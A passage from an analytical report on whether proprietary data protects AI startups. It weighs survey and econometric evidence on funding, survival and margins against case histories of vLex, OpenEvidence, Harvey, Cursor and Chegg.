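These limits apply only to the data. The startup's whole business may be worth far more than its data, because a rival would still have to find customers and persuade them to switch. The rival may also not know in advance which route will work, and failed attempts add to the cost. But a new foundation model might do the job without any of this data, and then the rival wouldn't have to pay for a replacement.

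### Data that is hard to replace

Some data is hard to obtain by any of the four routes because it records an event that nobody can recreate. If a turbine breaks once in twenty years, only those who saved the sensor readings from that day have them. A rival can simulate a breakdown, but it can't check the simulation without real readings. Querying a product trained on the readings may reveal which conditions it flags as dangerous, but not the readings. The rival's only remaining option is to buy them, and the owner may refuse to sell.

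Regulated records are scarce because privacy law and security reviews restrict who can use them, even though many hospitals have them. Air Street Press notes that open datasets in regulated fields are rarer, older and smaller. Tempus's $200 million deal shows that such records can still be for sale. Regulation therefore makes replacing them slower and more expensive but doesn't prevent it, and a well-funded rival may get through the same reviews.

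Fresh operational data protects a company as long as new data keeps arriving. A delivery company knows which streets were blocked this morning, while a rival that buys last year's records learns little about today. Fresh data can also be bought, as in Reddit's deal with Google for a continuing feed, but a startup that depends on such a feed is vulnerable because the seller can stop future deliveries.

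Data on outcomes that take years to observe is the hardest to replace. A company that began tracking hip implants in 2016 now has ten years of results, and a rival that starts today will have to wait until 2036 to have as many, however much money it has. Experts can guess which implants will fail and models can generate plausible histories, but neither can supply the actual results. The data still loses value if surgeons stop using those implants.

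## Surveys and statistics on AI startups

If hard-to-replace data protects startups, startups that have it should raise more money, earn higher margins and survive longer than those that don't. Nearly all the direct evidence is about fundraising, and most of it comes from a single series of surveys.

### Proprietary data and venture funding

Bessen, Impink and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Data for AI Startup Growth*, contacted 2,517 AI startups. They drew most of these from Crunchbase, a database of young companies, choosing ones that had raised money, were still operating and hadn't gone public. Over 15 months, 325 startups (13%) replied. Executives ticked the kinds of data their product relied on, from a list that included "your firm's proprietary data", two kinds of data from customers, data from other suppliers, public data and synthetic data.

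The researchers then looked up how much venture capital each startup raised between January 2019 and May 2020. They had funding records for 159 of the startups that had answered the question about data. They dropped nine of these to make the startups with and without their own data more alike in age, size and location, which left 150.

Startups with data of their own raised more money. The outcome in this table is the natural logarithm of the dollars raised, and a positive coefficient means more funding than startups without their own data, after adjusting for age, earlier funding and a San Francisco headquarters:

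| Startups with data of their own | Startups in the regression | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150 | 2.66 | 1.02 |
| Those that also used customers' data | 150 | 1.91 | 1.10 |
| Those that used no customers' data | 150 | 4.82 | 1.68 |
| Those in markets where owning data is a major advantage | 61 | 4.53 | 1.93 |
| Those in other markets | 59 | −0.34 | 1.46 |

A coefficient twice as large as its standard error would seldom arise by chance alone. The coefficients in the first, third and fourth rows are at least twice their standard errors. The second falls just short, and the last row shows no sign of an effect.

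The last two rows group startups by whether their executives said owning data was a major advantage in their market. These rows are the study's best evidence that proprietary data gives a competitive advantage, because if owning data were only a sign of a well-run startup, it should go with higher funding in every market. But the grouping relies on the executives' own judgment, and each group has only about 60 startups.

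Bessen and colleagues also adjusted for the kinds of startups that tended not to reply, but the main coefficient is 2.66 with or without the adjustment. These figures come from the June 2021 working paper and may differ from those in the final article, which *Research Policy* published in 2022. The direction of the result apparently didn't change. Zhu and Motohashi (2024), in *The Fundraising of AI Startups*, summarise the 2022 article as finding that startups with proprietary data were more likely to secure later funding than those using public data.

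### Reading a coefficient of 2.66

Many startups raised nothing. Zero has no logarithm, so these startups enter the calculation with an arbitrary value of 0, which is the logarithm of one dollar. As a result, the coefficient of 2.66 doesn't mean about 14 times as much money, as it normally would on a logarithmic scale.

If every startup that raised money had raised $3.3 million, which has a logarithm of 15, the survey's average outcome of 4.33 would mean that about 29% of startups raised something. A coefficient of 2.66 would mean a difference of about 18 percentage points in the chance of raising anything. If the amounts were in thousands of dollars, the logarithm of the same sum would be 8.1 and the coefficient would be about 1.4. Someone who mistakenly converted the coefficient into a ratio of money raised would then get four times as much instead of 14 times, even though only the unit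 had changed.

Bessen and colleagues also ran a version that avoids this problem by recording only whether a startup's funding grew faster from 2019 onwards than before. Startups with their own data were 23 to 25 percentage points more likely to show faster growth, depending on the adjustments. About 22% of all respondents showed it, which implies roughly 33% of startups with their own data and 9% of the others.

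That very large difference is probably an overestimate. In a sample this small, only large estimates can reach statistical significance, so significant results tend to be exaggerated. The 95% confidence interval for the main coefficient runs from about 0.65 to 4.66. If each funded startup raised $3.3 million, the true difference in the chance of raising money could be anywhere from 4 to 31 percentage points.

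### Few startups used only public data

Bessen and colleagues conclude that proprietary data, as opposed to public data, drives later funding, but their survey can't really support the contrast with public data. Among the respondents, 41% used both their own data and customers' data, 15% used their own but not customers', 38% used customers' but not their own, and 6% used neither. So about 86% of the startups without their own data used customers' data, and the regression mostly compares startups that owned data with startups that depended on their customers for it.

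Investors might prefer the first group because customers can often supply their data to rivals too. Another possible explanation is that a startup that trains on customers' data already has revenue from them, so it may need less venture capital.

The executives surveyed also decided for themselves what counted as proprietary. One might tick the box for ten years of sensor readings that nobody else has, and another for a cleaned-up copy of public web pages. Nobody checked whether a rival could have obtained equivalent data, which is the third link in the data-moat claim.

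### Other explanations for the funding gap

Well-funded startups can buy data or pay people to create it, so funding may lead to proprietary data rather than the other way round. Bessen and colleagues acknowledge this and adjust for funding before 2019. The correlation between having proprietary data and earlier funding was only 0.006, which suggests that startups with their own data had not been better funded to begin with.

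*The Business of AI Startups* (Bessen, Impink and colleagues, 2018) describes a first round of the survey that ran from May to September 2018. If the later paper's 15-month survey period began with that round, it ended in the summer of 2019, after the period for measuring funding had started. In that case, some startups could have raised money and used it to buy data before answering the survey.

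Startups with their own data may also have been further along with their products. In the first round, 67% of startups were already shipping a product, 22% were testing one with users and 10% hadn't reached testing. The funding regression adjusts for a startup's age but not for its product stage. Zhu and Motohashi's study of 396 American AI startups suggests that this could matter a lot. They used archived copies of the startups' websites to see which ones had a prototype before their first large funding round, and found that about 48% did. They also measured visits to the sites as a sign of customer interest. Startups with prototypes attracted potential customers sooner, and the prototypes helped investors decide faster about technically ambitious companies.

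The 17-month funding period also adds noise. A startup that closed a large round in December 2018 might not have needed another until after May 2020, so the regression would treat it as having raised nothing.

In *Can startups generate a competitive advantage with AI tools*, Impink and Wright studied generative AI, which rivals can easily get, unlike proprietary data. They matched similar software startups and found that those using generative AI to develop products raised 15% less funding, especially in competitive markets where many similar startups had adopted it. Startups aiming at broad markets raised 30% more if they adopted generative AI within six months of its release. Investors seem to pay for what rivals don't have yet, which fits the argument that proprietary data gives startups an advantage. But a startup that develops its product more cheaply with AI needs less money, so lower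 funding isn't necessarily a bad sign.

### Customers' data and the right to reuse it

In the 2018 round of a survey of AI startups, 80% of respondents trained on customers' data. *Understanding How Startups Use AI-as-a-Service* (Impink, Sako and Seamans, 2024), which reports on the survey's sixth round, gives a figure of 83% for later rounds. About 37% of respondents agreed that training data was the most important factor in their success.

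Across-user learning depends on the right to reuse customers' data. Impink and colleagues report that 52% of respondents retain rights to reuse data, but don't make clear which respondents they mean. The figure follows a statement that 45% of startups using customers' data have legal contracts specifying its use. If the 52% covers everyone who uses customers' data, about 43% of all AI startups can reuse it. If it covers only those with such contracts, the share is about 19%. On either reading, most AI startups lack a clear right to pool their customers' data, and a startup that promises its product will improve with every new client should show the contract terms that allow it.

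The 2024 round added a question on whether customers could tailor the product with their own training data. Startups that allowed this were slightly less likely to have the right to reuse customers' data (a correlation of −0.17). Hagiu and Wright thought that a firm was easiest to defend when it combined within-user and across-user learning. These startups tended weakly to choose one or the other, perhaps because customers who want a private version of the product also want to keep their data private.

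Impink and colleagues also state that using customers' proprietary data is associated with better later performance, including more venture funding. The 2024 report gives no new estimate for this claim and cites the 2022 article. The claim seems to contradict the 2021 paper, in which using any customers' data had a small negative correlation with later funding (−0.16).

The most likely explanation is in the second row of the table above. Startups that used both their own data and customers' data raised more than those without their own data, with a coefficient of 1.91. This could be described as a benefit of customers' data, but most startups in the comparison group used customers' data too, so the groups differed in whether they also had their own. The 2022 article might also contain an analysis that the working paper lacked.

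These results don't justify telling founders to avoid customers' data. If the regression sample resembled the respondents as a whole, only about 23 of the 150 startups had their own data and no customers' data. Given the standard errors, the gap between 4.82 and 1.91 could be due to chance. These startups may also have been in different businesses, such as selling data, where customers wouldn't be expected to provide it.

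### Easier to start, still hard to grow

A startup with good data usually still depends on large technology companies for the other resources it needs. *The Role of Complementary Technical Asset in Scaling* (Impink, 2026) uses survey data from 669 AI-producing startups to study this dependence. Newcomers to older industries had to invest in their own production processes before they could compete, but an AI startup can use data-processing tools and infrastructure that established companies have already built. Impink finds that this makes it easier to enter the industry but does not remove the barriers to growing large, because the established companies still control what a growing startup needs.

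Impink also finds that startups' plans for growth, their intentions to sell the company and their access to funding are associated with how they share resources with large suppliers and how well they think the suppliers' technology suits them. This strengthens a doubt that Bessen and colleagues raised about their own result, that owning data might partly reflect a talent for forming partnerships, for instance with large cloud companies. If partnerships are associated with funding, as Impink's survey suggests, they may explain part of what was attributed to data. But Impink's results are also associations, and promising startups may find it easier to attract both partners and investors.

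The value of a given kind of data may also depend on the startup's strategy. Jang and Jang (2026), in *How Does AI Data Shape the Competitive Advantage of Artificial Intelligence Startups?*, combined case studies with cluster analysis, which groups similar firms statistically. They sorted AI startups into four types, focused on clients, quality, algorithms or growth. The kind of data a startup used affected its product's value and how well it could defend its position, but the effect depended on how specific an audience the data served.

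That is plausible. Records of one hospital's procedures might be invaluable for a product sold to that hospital and useless for a general medical chatbot. But the study is a one-page extended abstract with no sample size and no figures on revenue or survival. Cluster analysis also usually produces groups even when firms don't fall into natural types, so the four types are better treated as a description of startups than as a finding about which ones succeed.

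### Government data in China

*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) studies Chinese facial-recognition companies that won police and other public-security contracts. Its approach came closer than the startup surveys did to randomly assigning data to companies, which would be the ideal way to test whether data causes success.

A government contract can give a company far more data than it could collect itself. In an August 2018 contract, a police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million face images. The company could use such images to improve its algorithms, then use the same algorithms in a product for shops.

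Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 facial-recognition companies and matched them to a government database of nearly three million procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. They couldn't see how much data each company received, so they used a proxy: the number of high-resolution surveillance cameras per resident that the local government had bought by the time it awarded the contract. They classified contracts from areas above the median as data-rich and those from areas below it as data-scarce. The first public-security contract was data-rich for 387 companies and data-scarce for 532.

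They then compared how many new software products the two groups registered before and after that contract. Every company compared had won a police or security contract, so the general benefits of working for the state, such as money, reputation and political connections, should largely cancel out.

Over three years, the companies with data-rich contracts released about 1.9 more commercial products than the others, a 20.2% increase over their earlier output. The standard error was 0.55, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. These companies also released 2.9 more products for government customers, so the extra commercial products didn't replace government work.

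Companies with data-scarce contracts also increased their output, releasing about 5.8 more commercial products over the same three years, compared with 7.7 more for companies with data-rich contracts. The extra data therefore accounts for about a quarter of the larger increase. Data-scarce contracts also came with some data, so the study measures the value of having more data rather than of having any at all.

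The two groups were not alike at the start. Companies with data-rich contracts were older, had more capital ($35.3 million on average, against $19.9 million) and had already released more software. Beraja and colleagues tested several ways in which this could have misled them:

| Possible alternative explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| The companies were already growing faster | Compared output before the contract and found no difference in level or trend |
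| Stronger companies won the data-rich contracts | Adjusted for age, capital, funding rounds and earlier software |
| Data-rich contracts paid more, or came from richer areas | Adjusted for contract value, local income and the tasks required |
| The contract improved the company's reputation | Looked only at subsidiaries whose parent company already had a contract |
| The company had local political connections | Left out contracts in the company's home province |

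The effect survived all of these tests. It also survived leaving out Beijing and Shanghai, where connections might be worth the most.

Companies with data-rich contracts also produced more software for storing and managing data, which suggests that they were learning to handle large datasets as well as training on them. Beraja and colleagues think this skill wasn't the main source of the commercial products, because the result barely changed when they adjusted for how much data-management software each company had made before its contract.

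The sorting of products into commercial and government ones is a weaker point. Beraja and colleagues trained a neural network to do this from product descriptions, and its median accuracy for the type of customer was only 72%. If it labelled some government software as commercial, the measured increase in commercial products could include part of the larger increase in government products. But the result held when they counted only the products that the network classified with more confidence.

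More of the companies competed for data-rich contracts, and they submitted lower bids, so they evidently thought the data was worth paying for. Their lower bids resemble the entrant's below-cost pricing in Hagiu and Wright's model.

This is good evidence that data can help a company develop products, even for customers quite unlike the ones who provided it, but much weaker evidence for a data moat. Hundreds of companies won data-rich contracts, so a rival could often get similar data from another city's police. Beraja and colleagues couldn't observe profits, and a company with more products may still lose its market to a rival with one very good product. They did find that companies with more software had higher market values, but successful companies can also afford to write more software. Most of these companies also weren't startups, and those with data-rich contracts had been founded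 in 2007 on average.

### Survival, margins and exits

The German study *Big Data-based Management Decisions and Start-up Performance* (Rodepeter, Gschnaidtner and Hottenrott, 2023) followed startups up to seven years old between 2010 and 2018, and compared those using big-data analytics with similar ones that didn't. Those using analytics were more likely to obtain venture capital but less likely to survive. They had higher costs, mainly for staff, and less predictable sales.

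Among the startups that survived, those using big data had higher sales and hired faster. Comparing only survivors can be misleading, though. In a hypothetical example, 60 of 100 startups using big data survive, with average sales of $1.3 million, and 75 of 100 others survive, with average sales of $1.1 million. The surviving users sell 18% more, but sales per startup founded are $780,000 for users and $825,000 for the others. Rodepeter and colleagues' results don't imply that big data was a bad choice overall. An investor with 50 startups may accept more failures in return for a few large successes, while a founder with only one startup may not.

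The study sorts startups by whether they analysed large datasets, which could have been public, not by whether they owned data that rivals couldn't get. So the result doesn't show that proprietary data makes startups fail, but it does mean the higher funding in Bessen and colleagues' survey can't serve as a proxy for survival.

There seem to be no published figures for 2025 or 2026 that break down startups' survival, margins or exits by the type of data they hold. The available statistics cover startups in general:

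- Gross margins, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a product, averaged 41% for AI products in 2024 and 45% in 2025, with 52% projected for 2026. Upstarts Media's *Exclusive Data* takes these figures from a survey of about 300 executives by the investment firm ICONIQ.
- At the seed stage, usually a startup's first round from professional investors, 16.1% of companies failed, according to PitchBook's *The State of Consumer AI* (2026). They had received 34.8% of the money invested at that stage. At Series B, two rounds later, 97.1% of companies survived.
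- Startups that use Carta, which manages companies' share records, completed 421 sales to other companies in the first half of 2026, according to Carta's *For startups seeking an exit in 2026, AI-powered growth is the difference* (2026).

A breakdown of the acquisition figures would be particularly useful, because a buyer may want a startup mainly for its data. Impink and colleagues suggest that customers may also buy their suppliers because a contract can't specify in advance who should benefit from every improvement to a model or who is liable when training goes wrong. An acquisition removes the need to settle these questions. In their survey, however, neither the right to reuse customers' data nor customers' ability to tailor the product was significantly correlated with acquisition. The survey covers the exits startups plan over the next two years, so this result probably reflects founders'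 intentions more than completed sales.

A study of survival would need many more startups than Bessen and colleagues had. If proprietary data halved a failure rate of 16%, researchers would need about 250 startups with such data and 250 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. They would also have to record what data each startup held at the beginning and whether rivals could get it, then wait several years. Investors with large portfolios could assemble much of this information from their own files.

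## Company histories

Company histories often show whether a startup had exclusive data before it attracted customers, which a one-time survey can't show. If many doctors or lawyers were already using a product before its maker had any exclusive data, something else attracted them.

### The case for "walled gardens"

Andrusko and Rampell (2025), in *Fruits of the Walled Garden*, make the best-known recent case for data moats. They wrote it for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which had published Casado and Lauten's sceptical essay in 2019. They argue that the companies that rent out foundation models have begun to sell finished products too, and compare OpenAI and Anthropic to farms that used to supply restaurants and now run their own. In their view, a startup can try to build a better product with the same models, or it can find data that nobody else can get.

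Andrusko and Rampell recommend building data collections in fields they call walled gardens. In these fields, the valuable data is not freely available on the web, getting it takes a licence, credentials or legal compliance, and somebody constantly updates and checks it. Building a collection takes years of deals and digitising, but they say the result is nearly impossible to copy. Their two case studies are vLex in law and OpenEvidence in medicine.

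### vLex

vLex began in Spain in 2000. Spanish court decisions, statutes and regulations were scattered across regional jurisdictions, often in formats that a computer couldn't read, and vLex spent two decades acquiring, licensing and digitising them. When language models became good enough to answer legal questions, it already had documents for them to search. Andrusko and Rampell argue that a general model can write a sophisticated brief and still lose the case because it missed a few critical precedents.

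Much of this material was public law, so vLex's advantage came from having found, cleaned and organised it. A rival could do the same work or buy a company that had already done it. vLex did the latter in the United States in 2023, when it bought Fastcase, a leading database of American case law, according to National Magazine's *How Clio's big moves in AI will affect legal practice*. LexisNexis and Westlaw already had large American collections, so outside Spain vLex was catching up with older archives.

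vLex then sold itself. Clio, which makes software for running law firms, agreed in June 2025 to buy it for $1 billion, and the deal closed that November after Spanish regulators approved it, as LawSites' *Clio Completes Historic $1 Billion vLex Acquisition* (2025) reports. Andrusko and Rampell published their essay more than three months after the announcement but don't mention the sale.

The price shows that Clio valued the archive highly. Clio counts more than a billion documents in vLex's library, so it paid about a dollar per document, but the price also covered more than 350 employees, an AI assistant called Vincent, and vLex's customers. LawSites reports 2.8 million registered users, including people who have access through universities and other partners.

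Clio said it bought vLex to connect legal research with the software lawyers use to manage cases, draft documents and send bills. That reason concerns workflow as much as data. vLex's majority owner, the private equity firm Oakley Capital, chose to take Clio stock as part of the deal, so it apparently thought the archive would be worth more inside Clio's product than alone.

vLex's slow start also makes it an awkward model for a startup. At a 20% annual cost of capital, $1 billion received after 25 years is worth only about $10.5 million at the beginning. That ignores the profits vLex made along the way, but a venture fund would rarely wait so long. The time it takes to build such an archive keeps rivals out, and it keeps most founders out too.

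### OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence answers doctors' clinical questions with citations to medical literature. Andrusko and Rampell describe years of partnerships and licensing agreements that gave it vetted research, much of it behind paywalls. Its best-known licences came after it had started to grow quickly, though:

| Date | Licence | Size of the company at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | None of those below | $7.9 million in annualised revenue |
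| February 2025 | *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) | $1 billion valuation |
| June 2025 | *JAMA* and its sister journals | 350,000 registered doctors, $50 million in annualised revenue |
| March 2026 | Wiley, with more than 400 journals | $12 billion valuation (January) |
| August 2026 | Springer Nature | $15 billion valuation (September) |

The revenue figures are estimates from Sacra's *OpenEvidence at $50M/year growing 30% MoM*. It says that word-of-mouth growth among doctors led to the NEJM and JAMA deals, which then added to the company's credibility. The number of doctors comes from OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, as quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *JAMA signs multi-year deal with OpenEvidence to inform AI-powered medical search engine*.

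Sequoia Capital, an investor in OpenEvidence, gives a similar account in *The AI Product Going Viral With Doctors*. It says the company won over publishers by sending millions of physician visits to their journals' pages. The audience therefore helped it get the data. Better data may then have brought more doctors. Revenue grew about sixfold in the half-year that included both deals, but it was already growing fast, and nobody has published a comparison that would separate the effect of the data from that existing growth.

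Rivals' access to the same journals depends on OpenEvidence's contracts with the publishers. Sacra calls the NEJM and JAMA deals exclusive. OpenEvidence (2025) announced the NEJM deal as a "multi-year content agreement" covering everything the NEJM group had published since 1990. When the agreement expires, the publisher can offer the journals to someone else or ask for more money. The more recent Springer Nature deal is a subscription agreement, according to *Springer Nature and OpenEvidence announce agreement to maximise exposure of trusted findings* (2026).

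Publishers have already started asking for more. Sacra's *OpenEvidence's licensed journal moat* reports that Wiley got an equity stake along with its five-year deal. *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish article that draws on the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenEvidence expects $400 million to $500 million in advertising revenue in 2026. If losing one publisher's journals would cost it 5% of $450 million, the midpoint of that range, it should be willing to pay up to $22.5 million a year to keep them, ignoring its other costs. The publisher's bargaining power grows with the startup's success, so licensed data can attract customers while its owner takes much of the profit.

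Nadler puts more weight on data that OpenEvidence generates itself. Doctors have brought it hundreds of millions of real consultations, and "that feedback loop is incredibly hard to replicate", he told HLTH (2026). Stenlund reports 42 million questions in one month, and a rival with a tenth of that traffic would need ten months to collect as many. The questions show what doctors wanted to know, but finding out whether the answers were right or the patients recovered requires connecting the questions with later records.

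Price and distribution are at least as good an explanation for OpenEvidence's lead as proprietary data. Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026), citing NBC News, says the core product is free to licensed providers and that drug and device makers pay for it through advertising. Investors quoted in MedCity News' *Thunderstruck By OpenEvidence’s $12B Valuation?* (2026) pointed to its strategy of going straight to doctors, who could start using it without waiting for a hospital to buy it. Sacra estimates that advertisers pay $70 to more than $150 per thousand ad views to reach these doctors, compared with $5 to $15 on Facebook or Instagram.

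Because OpenEvidence is free, rivals also have little room to use the below-cost pricing that lets entrants win in Hagiu and Wright's model. OpenAI and Anthropic have both launched healthcare products and could afford to give them away, but that would only match OpenEvidence's price.

In December 2026, OpenEvidence offered every American health system free integration with its electronic records (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). The offer covers any brand of record system and has no licence fee (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*). Once a hospital has set this up and its doctors can get answers without leaving the patient's record, a rival that is only slightly better will struggle to replace OpenEvidence.

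Regulatory approval doesn't seem to explain OpenEvidence's lead. The company checks doctors' federal provider numbers when they sign up, which makes its audience valuable to advertisers, but a competitor can ask for the same numbers. Stenlund reports that OpenEvidence has also withdrawn from the EU and the UK, so its lead is mainly American. Doximity, a US competitor, is a professional network for doctors that also relies on advertising. The two companies sued each other amid claims of corporate espionage and settled in October 2026 (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*).

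### Harvey

Harvey's success shows that a legal AI company can start without an archive of legal documents. Winston Weinberg, a former litigator, and Gabe Pereyra, a former DeepMind researcher, had none when they founded it in 2022. They emailed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and OpenAI's startup fund led their first funding round, according to 新智元's *叛变！OpenAI亲儿子竟然选了Kimi K3* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology press. Before it trained its own model, Harvey rented models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and sent each request to whichever one suited it.

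Harvey got access to LexisNexis's archive in June 2025 through an alliance between the two companies. LexisNexis (2025) said Harvey's customers would be able to use its American case law and statutes, along with Shepard's Citations, which shows whether later courts have overruled a decision. Harvey's *Introducing Ask LexisNexis®* describes how lawyers previously had to research on one service and draft on another.

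LexisNexis gave up very little in its partnership with Harvey. Its models generate the answers on its own infrastructure, according to Coverager's *LexisNexis partners with Harvey*, so Harvey doesn't receive a copy of the archive to train on. Lawyers using Harvey also need a LexisNexis subscription, according to *LexisNexis Partners with Harvey in Strategic AI Alliance*. A LexisNexis executive said in Artificial Lawyer's *LexisNexis + Harvey Announce Alliance* (2025) that nearly all of Harvey's customers were already LexisNexis customers.

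LexisNexis's archive held its value, since lawyers went on paying for it. But owning the archive didn't stop a newcomer from building a large business in a related market, because the newcomer's customers already had access to it. A founder assessing whether a rival's archive is a barrier could start by asking how many potential customers subscribe to it.

By September 2026 Harvey had more than 3,000 customers, up from 1,300 in March, and over $400 million in annual recurring revenue, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation*. That is about $133,000 per customer. Ambrogi (2026), in *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*, gives a slightly lower valuation of $15.5 billion and reports that the company has raised more than $1.5 billion since 2022. Lewallen (2026), in *Harvey held preliminary meetings with Latham advisors over potential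 listing*, reports that Harvey was exploring a stock-market listing in November. Its competitor Legora also hopes to go public.

By then, Harvey's dependence on its suppliers had become a problem. Anthropic released a document-review plug-in for lawyers, and OpenAI hired the founder of the contract-software company Ironclad to run its own legal business. 新智元 reports that Pereyra described such companies as future competitors. It also reports that Harvey was processing 13 trillion tokens a month. At an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost $156 million a year, or 39% of Harvey's revenue.

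In August 2026 Harvey introduced its first in-house model, Tenet, which it fine-tuned from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3. The work took about 150 Nvidia processors and two months, according to 观察者网's *又一家！美国法律AI公司放弃美国模型，转用Kimi K3* (2026). At an assumed $5 per processor-hour, that comes to about $1.1 million, or 0.2% of the $550 million Harvey raised a few weeks later. Salaries, failed runs and legal experts' time would add to the cost, but a funded competitor could afford the computing.

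Harvey now sees how lawyers at 3,000 organisations work, which could become a data advantage. But it is doubtful that Harvey can pool what it learns, because much of what its customers type is confidential to their own clients. It announced the September funding round as a way to help legal teams "own their intelligence", which sounds more like within-user learning than pooling. Capital, an early start, speed and a customer list that includes the law firm Latham & Watkins explain its growth more easily than data does.

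### Cursor

Cursor is the best example of a company gaining an advantage by learning from how people use its product. Before Cursor's success, Tunguz (2023) predicted in *Usage as the Moat in AI* that usage would give companies a lasting edge, while capital and technical skill would give them only a temporary one. More queries expose more of a product's weaknesses, engineers fix them, and the better product attracts more users.

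Tunguz's essay offers weak evidence. It cites an experiment in which a model learned from its own mistakes, with help from a second model, and raised its accuracy from 75% to 97% over 12 tries. The experiment involved no customers. If models can improve this way, a startup needs fewer users to learn from.

Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts or ignores the suggestion, so every suggestion produces a free label. Cursor reported in September 2025 that Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day, and that reinforcement learning on users' reactions had produced a model that made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), but Tab interrupted them with fewer bad ones. If they had accepted a quarter of suggestions before the change, they would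 now ignore about 28% fewer.

This kind of training works best on reactions to the current version of the model, and old logs lose much of their value as soon as the model changes. Cursor therefore has to keep releasing new versions and collecting fresh responses. Its protection comes from its flow of users, as in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, but a competitor with many programmers among its users can collect similar data, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all sell coding tools.

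Cursor also needed capital despite its usage data, and it joined SpaceX to get more computing power. Programmers had reasons to like Cursor besides what it learned from that data. It was early, it let them choose among several suppliers' models, and it resembled the editor many of them already used.

### Chegg

Chegg sold students subscriptions to a large proprietary archive of textbook solutions and expert-written answers, which it had paid for over many years. In April 2023 it announced a study assistant that would combine the archive with OpenAI's GPT-4. This plan was roughly in line with the view that proprietary data protects a company from competitors.

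Two weeks later, Chegg's chief executive told investors that ChatGPT was hurting sign-ups, and the company's shares lost almost half their value in a day. Its annual revenue fell from $767 million in 2022 to $618 million in 2024. In October 2025 Chegg cut 45% of its staff and blamed AI and a drop in traffic from Google.

Chegg's archive failed at the third link in the data-moat claim. Students didn't need Chegg's solution to a physics problem, because a general model could work out a new one. ChatGPT was also free, while Chegg charged a monthly fee, so ChatGPT would have taken customers even if its answers were somewhat worse. The models that damaged Chegg can make a legal archive more useful, because a model can't work out what a Spanish court decided in 1987 without a record of the decision.

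Chegg had problems besides AI. Its shares nearly halved in a single day in November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, when students were returning from the pandemic and enrolment was weak. Chegg might have shrunk without AI, though probably not as fast.

American newspapers lost a different kind of data advantage, their knowledge of who their readers were. Advertisers who wanted to reach those readers had to buy space in the newspapers. Chavez, who ran an advertising-software company in 2004, recalls begging publishers not to sell their advertising space to Google cheaply. By running the advertisements, Google learned who read what and how much advertisers would pay. Advertisers could then reach the same people on other sites for much less. Chavez cites a fall in newspapers' advertising revenue from $49 billion in 2005 to less than $10 billion in 2022. Classified advertising moved to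 free websites over the same period, which would have hurt newspapers even if Google had learned nothing. Still, a startup could face a similar risk if its supplier can observe its customers.

### What changed between 2019 and 2025

a16z seems to have reversed itself between the two essays, but the earlier one already made an exception for restricted sources. Casado and Lauten named LexisNexis as a company with a lasting data advantage, and they thought that the work of assembling and cleaning public records could hold up a newcomer. vLex fits both descriptions. Their main target was the belief that a company with more of the same data as its rivals would keep pulling ahead, and Andrusko and Rampell don't defend that belief.

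In 2019 a startup mostly used records to train a model, and the ten-thousandth support ticket improved the model little. By 2025 it could let a general model search an archive. One missing document can then matter a great deal if it is the precedent that decides a case. Completeness and access therefore became more important relative to volume.

The likely competitor also changed. In the years between the two essays, a16z's *The New Business of AI and How It's Different From Traditional Software* warned that AI companies had weaker moats because models were becoming commodities, and found that their gross margins were often 50% to 60%, compared with 60% to 80% or more for comparable software companies. Cheap commodity models weakened a startup's technical edge but also lowered its costs. Andrusko and Rampell are responding to a harder problem, which is that the companies selling those models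 now want the startup's customers.

Their advice is still difficult to follow. They list six fields that they think nobody has claimed yet: supply chains, local government records, frontier science, cultural archives, niche industries such as veterinary medicine, and climate data. In several of these, the opportunity exists because many organisations each hold a small piece of the data. The shipping company Maersk has data on one part of world trade, and other organisations have the rest. But Maersk has little reason to give its data to only one startup, and it may ask for shares in return, as Wiley did. Town halls could give a second startup the same building permit records they gave the first. A startup that collects such records gets a head start and perhaps some skill at cleaning them, which is useful but doesn't make the data "nearly impossible to replicate".

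Casado and Lauten thought companies would defend themselves better with distinctive technology, industry knowledge, strong sales and talented staff. Harvey's history fits that advice fairly well. a16z has invested in both kinds of company, backing Harvey and OpenEvidence.

### The fall in data companies' shares

On January 30, 2026, Anthropic released plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its tool for office work, including the one for lawyers that worried Harvey. On February 3, shares in several companies that own large archives fell. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, fell about 16%; RELX, which owns LexisNexis, about 14%; and Wolters Kluwer, which owns the medical reference UpToDate, about 13%. Shares in many software companies fell too.

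The legal plug-in consisted largely of instructions for tasks such as reviewing contracts. It contained no archive of court decisions, so it couldn't replace Westlaw. Investors may have been worried about the other software these companies sell, or about who would control the interface lawyers work in. If lawyers start using Westlaw through Claude, Thomson Reuters could lose some of its power to set prices even if it keeps its archive.

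A share price reflects the profits that investors expect over a company's whole future, so a fall of this size says less about durability than it seems to. Take a company that will earn $1 per share next year, with profits growing 3% a year forever, and investors who require an 8% return. The share is worth 1/(0.08 − 0.03), or $20. If the price falls 15% to $17, any of these changes in expectations could explain it:

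- Profits will grow 2.1% a year instead of 3%.
- Each year brings a chance of about 0.9% that a rival wipes out the profits for good.
- Profits will grow as expected for 40 years and then stop.
- There is a 15% chance that the profits are about to disappear, and otherwise nothing has changed.

An investor who believed any of the first three would still think the archive well protected by a startup's standards. The share price doesn't show which one investors believed. It also reflects the whole company. RELX, for instance, owns LexisNexis but also publishes scientific journals and runs trade exhibitions. Investors could also have marked the shares down because they wanted a higher return for holding anything exposed to AI, without changing their view of the archives.

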